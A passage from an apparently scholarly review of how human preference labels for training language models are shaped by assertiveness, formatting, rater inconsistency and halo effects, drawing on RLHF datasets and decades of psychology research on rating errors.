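| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

Crowdworkers found factual errors in cautious texts a little over half as often as the researchers did, but in authoritative texts less than a tenth as often. They were also more likely to miss misrepresentations of the request when a text sounded authoritative. A text's complexity had no clear effect on their marks for factual errors.

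The researchers' percentages are consistent with only about 50 to 60 checked texts per style. With samples this small, the rise in their own rate from 12.5 to 24.6 percent could be due to chance. The widening of the gap from 5 to 22 points is a little over two standard errors, so it is harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers designed the experiment and acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased.

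The experiment shows that crowdworkers' marks depend on the style instruction, but the instruction changed more than the tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 percent. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin and told to sound cautious, it explained ordinary gin and suggested looking elsewhere for a recipe. The same model gave a full recipe when told to sound authoritative. A rater who preferred the second answer might have wanted the recipe rather than the authoritative tone.

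Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68 across all the texts, and texts written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. Hosking and colleagues note that the correlation can't show whether raters reward confidence itself or whether answers with good content also tend to sound confident. They also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another model, Command, at the same quality score. They treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the two models differed in other ways too.

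Later work on much larger datasets gives this idea mixed support. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed votes on roughly 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo rated each answer on 28 properties, such as politeness and correctness, and length was measured by word count. A regression estimated how much each property helped an answer win when the other measured properties were equal. Admitting limits was among the three least preferred properties in each of nine selected groups of conversations.

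Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that raters' preference for confidence varied with the dataset. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a predicted win rate 14 percentage points lower. On Reddit, definitive answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, a dataset that encouraged people to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points, and answers that declined to give any opinion on controversial topics lost 14. Both studies report co-occurrence, so neither replicates the experiment on style, but they make it unlikely that raters have one fixed taste for confidence.

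### What regressions find in large datasets

The Chatbot Arena study also provides evidence on the finding that factual errors count for little. Li and colleagues express each property's weight as the chance that an answer wins if it does better on that property alone, so 50 percent means no effect. For human voters, the chance was 63 percent for fewer severe errors, 52 percent for fewer moderate errors and 49 percent for fewer minor ones. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, the figures were 76, 58 and 50 percent.

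GPT-4-Turbo also marked the errors, so its own figures partly measure how well its choices match its own error marks. An error that only the voters noticed would not be counted. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people care less about accuracy than the model does. When four of the researchers checked the error marks, they agreed with about 85 percent of them.

When a user's question expressed an opinion, voters liked support for that opinion more than any other property. This fits with sycophancy, but the study didn't vary the opinion to see whether the vote would change. A regression can also credit the wrong feature. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which a label seems to show a preference for detail, but the rater's written explanation praised an open and considerate tone.

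The two regressions described so far could test only properties the researchers had thought to list. Movva and colleagues avoided this by using software to discover the features. They converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a larger set. The set had 32 features per dataset, and a typical pair used about four. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how each feature changed the predicted win rate, holding the difference in length fixed.

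Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, a short list of readable features scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same labels. The features therefore capture a good part of what can be predicted from the labels. The researchers warn that the features may not have caused the raters' choices.

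In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically in the center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. But the regression has no term for whether sustainability is relevant to the prompt, so the result looks like a general dislike of the subject. A reward model could likewise learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

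Adding the prompt to the embeddings did not improve predictions of which answer won, possibly because the prompt can often be inferred from the answer. If an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000", readers can infer both the destination and the budget, so the answer's embedding may already contain much of what the prompt would add. Raters also saw each pair only under its own prompt, so the result doesn't show that their choices would stay the same under a different one.

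A dataset can reveal a preference for a feature only if the answers differ in that feature. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, which produced more differences in content.

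Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Refusals had the largest effect on Chatbot Arena, where they lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points and often lost to an answer with unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. The datasets had different raters, prompts, answers and instructions, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the reversals. The reversals suggest, though, that a model trained on a mixture of datasets may learn an average that describes none of them.

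Movva and colleagues also reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where voters had rejected a refusal in favour of unsafe content. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the right answer on 8.9 percent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 percent. With 1,000 labels reversed, it reached 46.2 percent, and its performance on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. The experiment shows that the reward model depends on its labels, but it doesn't explain why the voters rejected the refusals.

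### Do people prefer formatting?

Studies of formatting show the same gap between what researchers have measured in people and what they have tested in models. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted format features in the answers compared in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Bold type appeared in 7.6 percent of winners and 4.5 percent of losers, and lists appeared in 38.8 percent of winners and 31.7 percent of losers.

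The difference for bold type looks small because most answers had none. Bold type appeared in 7.6 percent of winning answers and 4.5 percent of losing ones. When only one answer in a pair used it, that answer won 63 percent of the time if no pair had bold type in both answers, and more often if some did. The same reasoning gives at least 55 percent for lists. These associations are sizeable, but a model that writes bold headings may also write better answers.

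The association between formatting and raters' choices remains after adjusting for length. In the Chatbot Arena data that Movva and colleagues analysed, headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 points at equal length. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Raters in that dataset varied more on this feature than on any other, and the regression estimates that 18 percent of them preferred paragraphs. A model that gives formatting the same weight for every rater would treat this minority's preference as noise.

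Zhang and colleagues describe people as having strong format biases, but their direct test used models as judges. They removed one format feature from an answer and asked the models which version was better. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This shows that the model's choice depends on formatting, but showing the same for people would require them to judge comparable pairs. Zhang and colleagues also say GPT-4 generally favors these formats more than people do. However, the human votes and GPT-4 judgments come from different sets of answers, and bold type was far more common in the set GPT-4 judged, so the counts alone are weak evidence for this claim.

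### Is there a stable preference to decompose?

So far we have assumed that a rater shown the same two answers again would make the same choice. If the choice changed with the form of the question or from day to day, there might be less of a stable preference to decompose than the regressions imply.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) varied how they asked raters to judge answers. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science and took 720 prompts from HH-RLHF, each with two answers. Each student rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, compared the same answers in pairs, with the option to say that neither was better. The researchers converted each pair of single ratings into a preference, treating equal ratings as a tie.

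The two formats gave the same result 60 percent of the time. In another 28 percent of cases, the student declared a tie in one format but favoured an answer in the other. In the remaining 12 percent, the preference reversed. For comparison, two different students agreed on 59 percent of pairs when both used the paired format. In other words, a student's own ratings predicted their later choices about as well as another student's choices did. (A measure that adjusts for chance and treats reversals as worse than ties puts agreement with oneself somewhat higher, at 0.50 compared with 0.40.)

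The pairs people disagreed about also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous if two students' scores for it differed by at least three points. The ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that much of the disagreement didn't come from a fixed set of difficult answers.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the change was due to the format, because no students did the same task twice. If they had, and had given the same answer 90 percent of the time, the format would account for most of the difference. If they had given the same answer only 60 percent of the time, ordinary inconsistency would be enough to explain it. The low rate of outright reversals is somewhat reassuring for people who train on the labels, though many of the ties would become arbitrary choices in an interface that forces raters to pick.

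*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters know what they chose. Fifty online participants compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. On 4 of about 20 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

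Researchers call this choice blindness and had already found it in choices between photographs of faces. It is good evidence that raters can't be relied on to recognise or explain their choices, but weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary. The page showed a single unlabelled answer, so to notice the swap, participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave explanations that matched the answer they had really chosen. Wu varied the page shown after the choice, and participants could have had good reasons for the choice itself.

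Participants in the study agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, and chance alone would give 50 percent. For many of these pairs, the label may depend more on who judged the pair than on the answers.

Wu also reversed training labels at random to test how unreliable data affects reward models. Reversing 10 percent of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would barely detect the problem. Reversing half left the labels with no information about which answer was better, yet the correlation between the resulting scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model may therefore rely more on length when labels become less reliable, even if the errors don't favour long answers.

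### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material more than once. In 136 of these, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of the 136 inconsistent cases, 44 involved exactly identical text. The researchers sorted these 44 by likely cause and judged that 57 percent reflected no real preference. That percentage applies only to these inconsistent cases, not to PRISM's labels as a whole.

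For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The participants rated requests instead of comparing answers, so the data are only indirect evidence about preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent in meaning. In 17 percent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. In a pair about disabling a reactor's safety controls, one person gave 100 to the first wording and 0 to the second. But the average rating also fell from 80 to 65, which suggests that many people saw a real difference between the requests.

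The most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The filtering worked as follows:

1. Three language models assigned the prompts to 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed.
2. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores. They called the result the inconsistency ratio.
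3. They split the raters at the median ratio, so the filter removed half of them.
4. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

The headline figure doesn't quite match the detailed results. In those, the verdicts on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) flipped when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and another 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. The headline may combine the two counts, which add up to 28, or 18.7 percent. Some verdicts would flip even with a random half of the raters, because the dataset deliberately includes many borderline prompts, and the counts don't subtract these.

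A bigger problem is that the ratio can make careful judgment look like inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a question about prevention to a request for methods. One rater scores them all at 90 and scores harmless themes at 20. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and uses the same range for every theme. The first rater has a ratio near zero. The second has a ratio near one, which the method treats as no better than random, even though that rater might give exactly the same scores a month later.

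PluriHarms makes this likely, because its creators generated versions of each request at eleven levels of harm and chose prompts from across the range. The problem could also help explain why raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, but it may instead arise because people who regard everything in a sensitive theme as very harmful have little room to vary their scores. The reanalysis shows that the verdicts depend on which raters a developer keeps. It does not show whether the filter keeps the right ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that the filter's effect on reward models is still an open question.

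Li, Mire and colleagues had interpreted the disagreement in the same ratings as a sign of differing values. In their regressions, features of the prompts explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while raters' traits explained 2 percent alone and 7 percent when interactions among the traits were included. Some traits had a statistically clear association with ratings. For example, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings. But traits explain so little of the variation that most of the disagreement could still come from either unmeasured values or inconsistency. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would help separate the two.

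### Could the rater's state affect the labels?

A rater's choices might also shift with fatigue or distress. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward, for example by making strongly reassuring answers more appealing. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and don't claim to have found the effect in any model's training data.

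The argument uses the Bradley-Terry formula but lets an answer's score depend on the rater's state as well as on the prompt. The dataset records an average over those states. Suppose rested raters choose the more reassuring of two answers 50 percent of the time and strained raters choose it 70 percent of the time. If strained raters supply 40 percent of the labels, the reassuring answer wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58 percent of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 58 percent more precise. If strain instead pushed some raters toward reassurance and others away from it by the same amount, the effects would largely cancel and look like ordinary noise.

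Shared working conditions could make the problem harder to spot. Developers often check quality by measuring whether raters agree, but if raters all work the same long hours, their ratings might all move in the same direction and agree more.

There is little evidence for the first step. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and less from people who compare helpful answers. An effect on preference raters' choices is still plausible, because the same workers may do both tasks and preference tasks can include distressing material. Preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier, so the effect is hard to look for in existing labels. A direct test would have the same raters judge the same pairs both when rested and after hours of distressing work, in random order.

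## How does a general impression colour ratings of separate qualities?

A developer who wants to know why raters prefer an answer can ask them to score qualities such as correctness, clarity and tone separately, instead of asking for a single choice. These scores would show which qualities lay behind the preference if raters judged each one independently. But people who like something overall tend to rate all its qualities highly, which is known as the halo effect. Psychologists have studied this effect for a century, mostly in ratings of people.

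### From army ratings to a warm lecturer

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described how a general impression colours ratings of separate qualities in 1920, after examining army officers' ratings of their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook from the 1920s, lists some of his figures. One judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.51 with those for physique. When eight judges rated the same cadets, ratings of flying ability correlated on average at 0.67 with ratings of general ability as an officer.

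Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too similar to one another. Intelligence may well correlate with leadership, but it is hard to believe that it correlates almost as closely with physique. His explanation was that raters saw each man as good or inferior in general and tended "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling" (reproduced in CiteOriginal, an online collection of quoted definitions).

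This argument depends on how closely the qualities are actually related, which can't be determined from the ratings. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations among ratings can't even prove that the effect exists. Likeable people may be better looking on average. Raters may also differ in what they value. A football player might like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater's scores for likability and looks will correlate, although neither score influenced the other. An expert might judge an answer's clarity by its technical terms and its usefulness by its exact figures. If those features usually appear together, the expert's two scores will correlate without any halo effect.

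Nisbett and Wilson therefore varied raters' general impression and measured the effect on their other ratings. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 American students watched one interview and rated how much they would like him and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

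Liking averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one, and the other ratings were also higher for the warm version. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Opinions of his accent were evenly split in the warm version but overwhelmingly negative in the cold one. The reported test statistics imply that warmth raised the ratings by roughly 0.9 standard deviations for appearance, 0.75 for mannerisms and 0.7 for accent, compared with 1.6 for liking itself.

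Nisbett and Wilson checked whether the lecturer really did look better in the warm role, perhaps because he smiled more. They showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both versions. A sample this small could have missed a modest difference, and silent tapes couldn't reveal whether he softened his accent. A later experiment, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, varied what students were told about a lecturer. Those led to believe he was warm rated him a more effective teacher, and also more humorous and less irritable.

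The students in the 1977 experiment seemed unaware of the effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking the instructor had influenced their other ratings, and most said it hadn't. They asked another 56 whether those other qualities had influenced their liking, and the students who had seen the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. These students probably had the direction wrong, although his accent may have been irritating enough to count against him. Asking raters whether a general impression affected their scores is unlikely to reveal halo.

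Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish two strengths of the effect. In the weak form, people use a general impression to fill in what they don't know. In the strong form, the impression changes judgments they have enough information to make separately. A rater who can't check a boiling time may guess from an answer's polish that the time is right, which is sensible if polished answers are usually right. It would be more worrying if polish changed the verdict of a rater who knew the correct time.

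Nisbett and Wilson summarise an earlier experiment that comes closest to the task of rating written answers. In it, Landy and Sigall found that male students rated an essay substantially higher when they believed its writer was an attractive woman than when they believed she was unattractive. The students could read the essay themselves, so they did not need to guess its quality from the writer's looks. The effect was especially large when the essay was poor.

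### When halo fails to appear

Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025), in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, found no effect of attractiveness in a similar setting. They gave 302 psychology students an account of a fictional student accused of plagiarism, with a photograph of an attractive or unattractive face. Participants rated the student's guilt, the right penalty and the seriousness of the case. The two groups' ratings of the faces differed by more than two standard deviations, but their three judgments of the case differed by about 0.05 standard deviations or less. With a sample this large, a true effect above 0.3 standard deviations would be unlikely to produce such results. A second study, with 42 psychology researchers, also found no effect but was too small to show much.

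The experiment tests only one source of halo. Makin and colleagues didn't measure whether the photograph changed how much participants liked the student, and neither the photograph nor the story was on the screen when participants entered their ratings. The ratings of guilt, penalty and seriousness also correlated, perhaps because a serious and deliberate offence deserves a heavier penalty, or because participants formed a general impression of blame that the photograph didn't affect. Makin and colleagues warn that journals may be more likely to publish studies that find halo than studies that don't.

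The same rater may show different amounts of halo on different occasions. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, measured the stability of raters' halo errors on a scale where 1 would mean perfectly stable. Stability was only about 0.2 when raters observed different behaviour, whether or not they were rating different people. It was moderate only when raters saw the same people doing the same things. A developer therefore can't expect to measure a rater's halo on one batch of answers and subtract the same amount from the next.

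### True and illusory halo

In a 1981 review, the psychologist William Cooper distinguished true halo, the correlation that comes from real relationships between qualities, from illusory halo, which the rater adds. Ratings contain both, and researchers have often measured the total as if it were all error.

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, found four measures of halo in articles from the late 1970s: the correlations among ratings, how few factors could summarise those correlations, how little one person's scores varied across qualities, and whether particular raters favoured particular people. Real relationships between qualities can produce high readings on the first three. Suppose an answer about eggs is correct, clear and polite, and a careful rater gives it 5 out of 5 for each. The scores don't vary, so a measure based on their spread would show maximum halo.

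The correlation among ratings also does not closely follow the correlation among the qualities themselves. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. The correlations in their ratings changed relatively little, and only extreme differences in the true correlations produced reliable differences in the ratings.

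Some studies found ratings that were less correlated than the qualities themselves, which looks like "negative" halo. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990) reanalysed two such datasets and showed that raters could be adding positive halo while making other kinds of error. Suppose two qualities truly correlate at 0.60 and halo raises this to 0.75. If 30 percent of the variance in each rating is random error, the observed correlation will be 0.75 × 0.7, or about 0.53. A researcher who compared 0.53 with 0.60 would conclude that the raters had no halo.

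Researchers also can't estimate the amount of illusory halo from the amount of true halo. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the two, either for individual raters or for groups. Ratings of qualities that are actually closely related may contain a lot of illusory halo or very little.

### How one rating could affect another

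*Tests of three causal models of halo rater error* (Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro, 1994) compares three explanations of how halo arises. They lead to different predictions about how a rater would score an answer for correctness, clarity and friendliness.

In the general impression model, the rater forms an overall opinion that pulls every score toward it. Anything that improves that opinion should raise all three scores, even something the form doesn't mention, such as a neat layout.

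In the salient dimension model, one quality stands out and its score influences the scores for the other qualities. If friendliness is the salient quality, a friendlier answer will get a higher score for correctness too. A clearer answer will get a higher score for clarity but not for friendliness or correctness.

In the inadequate discrimination model, the rater doesn't distinguish between the qualities, so evidence for one counts toward another. For example, the rater may count a smooth explanation, which is evidence of clarity, as evidence of correctness too. The effect should be strongest between qualities that people easily confuse, and clearer definitions should reduce it.

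The models also predict different patterns of correlation. Suppose the qualities are unrelated in reality, and the general impression correlates at 0.8 with the correctness score and 0.7 with the clarity score. In the general impression model, the two scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and this correlation will disappear among answers that made equally good impressions. In the salient dimension model, the correlation between the two scores will disappear among answers with equal friendliness scores. In practice, the two models can be hard to tell apart because the general impression may closely follow friendliness.

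Lance and colleagues concluded that the general impression model was the most defensible. The type of halo might depend on the situation, so in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) examined whether they could create rating conditions that favoured each model. Solomonson and Lance (1997) still described the general impression model as the prevailing one and found their results consistent with it.

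Halo that comes from a general impression is hard to prevent by changing the rating form, because the impression can come from anything in the answer and raters may form it before they read the first question. If one salient quality caused the halo instead, a developer could drop that quality from the form or ask about it last. If raters were confusing the qualities, better definitions would help.

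### Subtracting the overall rating

If a general impression affects every score, one obvious remedy is to ask raters for an overall rating and remove its influence statistically. Nathan and Tippins investigated a claim that Landy and colleagues made in 1980, that partialling out a general impression in this way would give purer measures of job performance. Partialling means using the overall rating to predict each separate score, then keeping only the part that it fails to predict. The correlation between what remains of scores A and B is

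r(A, B without G) = [r(A, B) − r(A, G) r(B, G)] / √[(1 − r(A, G)²)(1 − r(B, G)²)]

where G is the overall rating and each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose the scores for correctness and clarity correlate at 0.64 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with the overall rating. The numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so partialling removes the correlation completely.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how the 0.64 arose. Suppose correctness and clarity are in fact unrelated, and raters take their general impression from the layout. Suppose also that each score is 0.8 times that impression plus 0.6 times the true quality, all in standard deviations. Partialling out the impression then leaves the true quality.

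Now suppose another group of raters judges both qualities perfectly. The qualities themselves correlate at 0.64, and these raters form their overall rating by adding the two scores and some unrelated considerations. The three correlations in the data are the same as before. But the overall rating now contains information about correctness, so partialling out that rating removes part of what the developer wanted to measure.

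| | Raters with halo | Accurate raters |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation between correctness and clarity | 0 | 0.64 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| How well the correctness score tracks true correctness | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The same after partialling | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Partialling corrects the first group's scores and damages the second group's by the same amount. We can't tell from the correlations which group we have. Preference labels have the same kind of ambiguity, because a liking for length and a liking for coverage can produce identical choices.

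Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, disputed the assumptions behind such corrections. They argued that every major part of the usual view was wrong or problematic: that halo is common, comes from raters' errors, inflates correlations and does harm. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices to measure the outcome of applied research.

One of their objections was that halo can sometimes make ratings more accurate. If good writers also tend to get facts right, an answer's general quality is evidence about its correctness. Suppose correctness correlates at 0.8 with general quality, which the rater can see clearly, but half the variance in the rater's direct judgement of correctness is error. That judgement alone correlates at 0.71 with actual correctness, while the best blend of the judgement and the general impression correlates at 0.86. A rater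 who used this blend would show halo, and removing the halo would make the scores less accurate.

In Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022), *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, raters assessed 196 applicants to a medical school in Hamburg. They recorded a first impression of each applicant within 30 seconds, before the applicant began a five-minute task, and then rated the applicant's performance. The two ratings, averaged over several tasks, correlated at 0.49. Each weakly predicted the results of communication exams 18 months later, but neither added to the other's prediction. Statistically removing the first impression from the performance ratings would therefore have left little or nothing that predicted the exams.

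Klusmann and colleagues also describe a case where partialling helped. Talamas and colleagues had people rate photographs of university students for attractiveness, conscientiousness and other traits. Perceived conscientiousness correlated with the students' actual academic performance, and the correlation rose when the researchers removed the influence of perceived attractiveness. Attractiveness didn't correlate with performance, so partialling removed a misleading influence. The researchers could tell because they had the students' academic results as well as the ratings.

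### What remains when different people do the rating

Another way to estimate illusory halo is to compare scores from the same rater with scores from different raters. If one supervisor rates an employee's effort and another rates their technical skill, the first supervisor's liking for the employee can't affect both ratings, so any correlation between them must come from something else.

Psychologists have long disputed how much of the correlation between ratings of different aspects of job performance is due to halo, the influence of a rater's general impression on ratings of separate qualities. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) report in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* that these ratings all tend to correlate positively, which suggests a general factor, a source of variation that all the aspects share. Some researchers had argued that the true correlations were small enough to treat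 the aspects as distinct, which would mean that much of the general factor was halo. Viswesvaran and Ones replied that individual raters' halo doesn't account for all of it, though they noted that researchers still disagree about what the rest means.

Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined studies from 90 years of research and found that a general factor still accounted for 60 percent of the total variance after they corrected for halo and three other kinds of measurement error. They estimated that halo had inflated the correlations between aspects by 33 percent when supervisors did the rating and by 63 percent when colleagues did, which would mean that most of the correlation is real. If two aspects truly correlated at 0.45, supervisors' ratings would show a correlation of about 0.60 and colleagues' ratings about 0.73.

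The 60 percent figure is corrected for error, so it doesn't mean that 60 percent of the variation in ordinary ratings reflects how well people work. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* reports that a general factor accounted for only 27.4 percent in the uncorrected correlations between raters. It also cites research in which only 21 to 25 percent of the variance in ratings came from the person being rated. The general factor may be important in principle even if a single rating measures it poorly.

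Comparing raters reveals only the halo effects they don't share. If two supervisors both favour tall employees, height will raise one supervisor's rating of effort and the other's rating of skill. The correlation between their ratings will then look like a real relationship between effort and skill. This matters for language models because the influences that worry developers most, such as length and formatting, may affect many raters in the same way.

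Psychiatrists have a similar dispute about whether a general factor lies behind many mental disorders or partly reflects who fills in the questionnaire. Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, defends the general factor, but also explains why its correlation with negative emotionality, a personality trait, varied so much between studies. The correlation exceeded 0.80 in two studies where the same person reported on both at the same time. It was around 0.20 in one study where mothers reported on their children's psychiatric problems and fathers on the children's emotionality. The studies differed in other ways too, so the gap isn't a direct measure of halo.

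### Several scores for one answer

Some feedback datasets, like these job ratings, score several qualities separately. In HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, and its successor HelpSteer2, people score each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scores answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In both HelpSteer datasets, helpfulness and correctness correlate strongly, while verbosity correlates much more weakly with either.

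Part of the strong correlation must be true halo. An answer that gives the wrong boiling time isn't very helpful, so accurate raters would lower its scores for both correctness and helpfulness. But raters impressed by a tidy layout might raise both scores, and the correlation would look the same.

The weaker correlations with verbosity show that raters don't repeat one score on every scale, but they are poor evidence against a halo effect. Verbosity isn't clearly good or bad, so a rater who likes an answer has no obvious reason to score it higher or lower for verbosity. The halo effect should be easiest to find on scales where one end is plainly better, but the qualities those scales measure are also the most likely to be truly related.

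True halo also depends on which answers a developer collects. Suppose half of a dataset comes from a strong model and half from a weak one, and the strong model averages two standard deviations higher on both correctness and clarity. Suppose also that the two qualities are unrelated among the answers of each model. Across the whole dataset, they will still correlate at 0.5, even if every rating is perfectly accurate. UltraFeedback deliberately uses models of very different ability, so some of its correlations may arise this way. Calculating the correlations separately for each model would remove this effect, but any remaining correlation could still be true or illusory halo.

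Developers need to know the difference because they may train a model to predict each score and then combine the predictions into a reward. Suppose a developer thinks raters care too much about layout and so gives correctness more weight. If a tidy layout also raised the correctness scores, the new weighting could increase the reward for layout.

Hosking and colleagues ran an experiment in which some texts answered a different request, which gives better evidence than a correlation. Raters marked these texts as self-contradictory more often. True halo is unlikely to explain this, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. A general impression may have lowered every judgment, or some raters may have shown inadequate discrimination by counting a conflict with the request as a contradiction within the text.

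### Ways to separate true from illusory halo

A developer who commissions new ratings can assign each quality to a different rater. If one person rates an answer's correctness and another rates its clarity, neither person's own opinion of the answer can link the two scores. If some answers also receive both scores from the same person, the developer can compare the correlation between scores from the same rater with the correlation between scores from different raters. The comparison has to allow for random disagreement between raters, which lowers a correlation even when there is no halo.

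Using separate raters for each quality doesn't remove a halo effect that all the raters share. Suppose half the answers have a tidy layout, which adds one standard deviation to every rater's score for whatever quality they are judging. If correctness and clarity are otherwise unrelated, one person's correctness scores will still correlate at 0.2 with another person's clarity scores. A rater who judges only correctness can also be swayed by the rest of the answer, so using separate raters doesn't guarantee that each score measures the intended quality.

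Changing the order of the questions tests whether one score affects the next. Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 study by Stockford and Bissell in which the correlation between two traits seemed to depend on how far apart they were on the rating form. If the developer assigns the order at random, and correctness and clarity correlate more strongly when their questions are adjacent, the order must have caused the difference. But if raters form an impression while reading the answer, it will affect every score, whatever the order.

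Order may matter for a different reason when a language model does the scoring. If the model writes several scores in one reply, it generates each score from text that includes the earlier ones. A researcher can test whether this has an effect by replacing the correctness score with a higher one before the model continues and checking whether the clarity score rises. Requesting each score separately would prevent earlier scores from influencing later ones, but a tidy layout could still raise every score.

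The most direct way to check for illusory halo is to compare ratings with a measure of the quality that doesn't come from the raters. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, Olderbak, Bader and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge psychopathic traits from photographs of 30 men whom professionals had assessed using interviews and available criminal records. The raters agreed with one another to some extent, but on average their ratings correlated at only 0.12 and 0.10 with the professional assessments of two groups of traits. Their ratings of traits such as attractiveness also influenced their judgments of psychopathy. Without the professional assessments, researchers could easily have mistaken the raters' agreement for accuracy.

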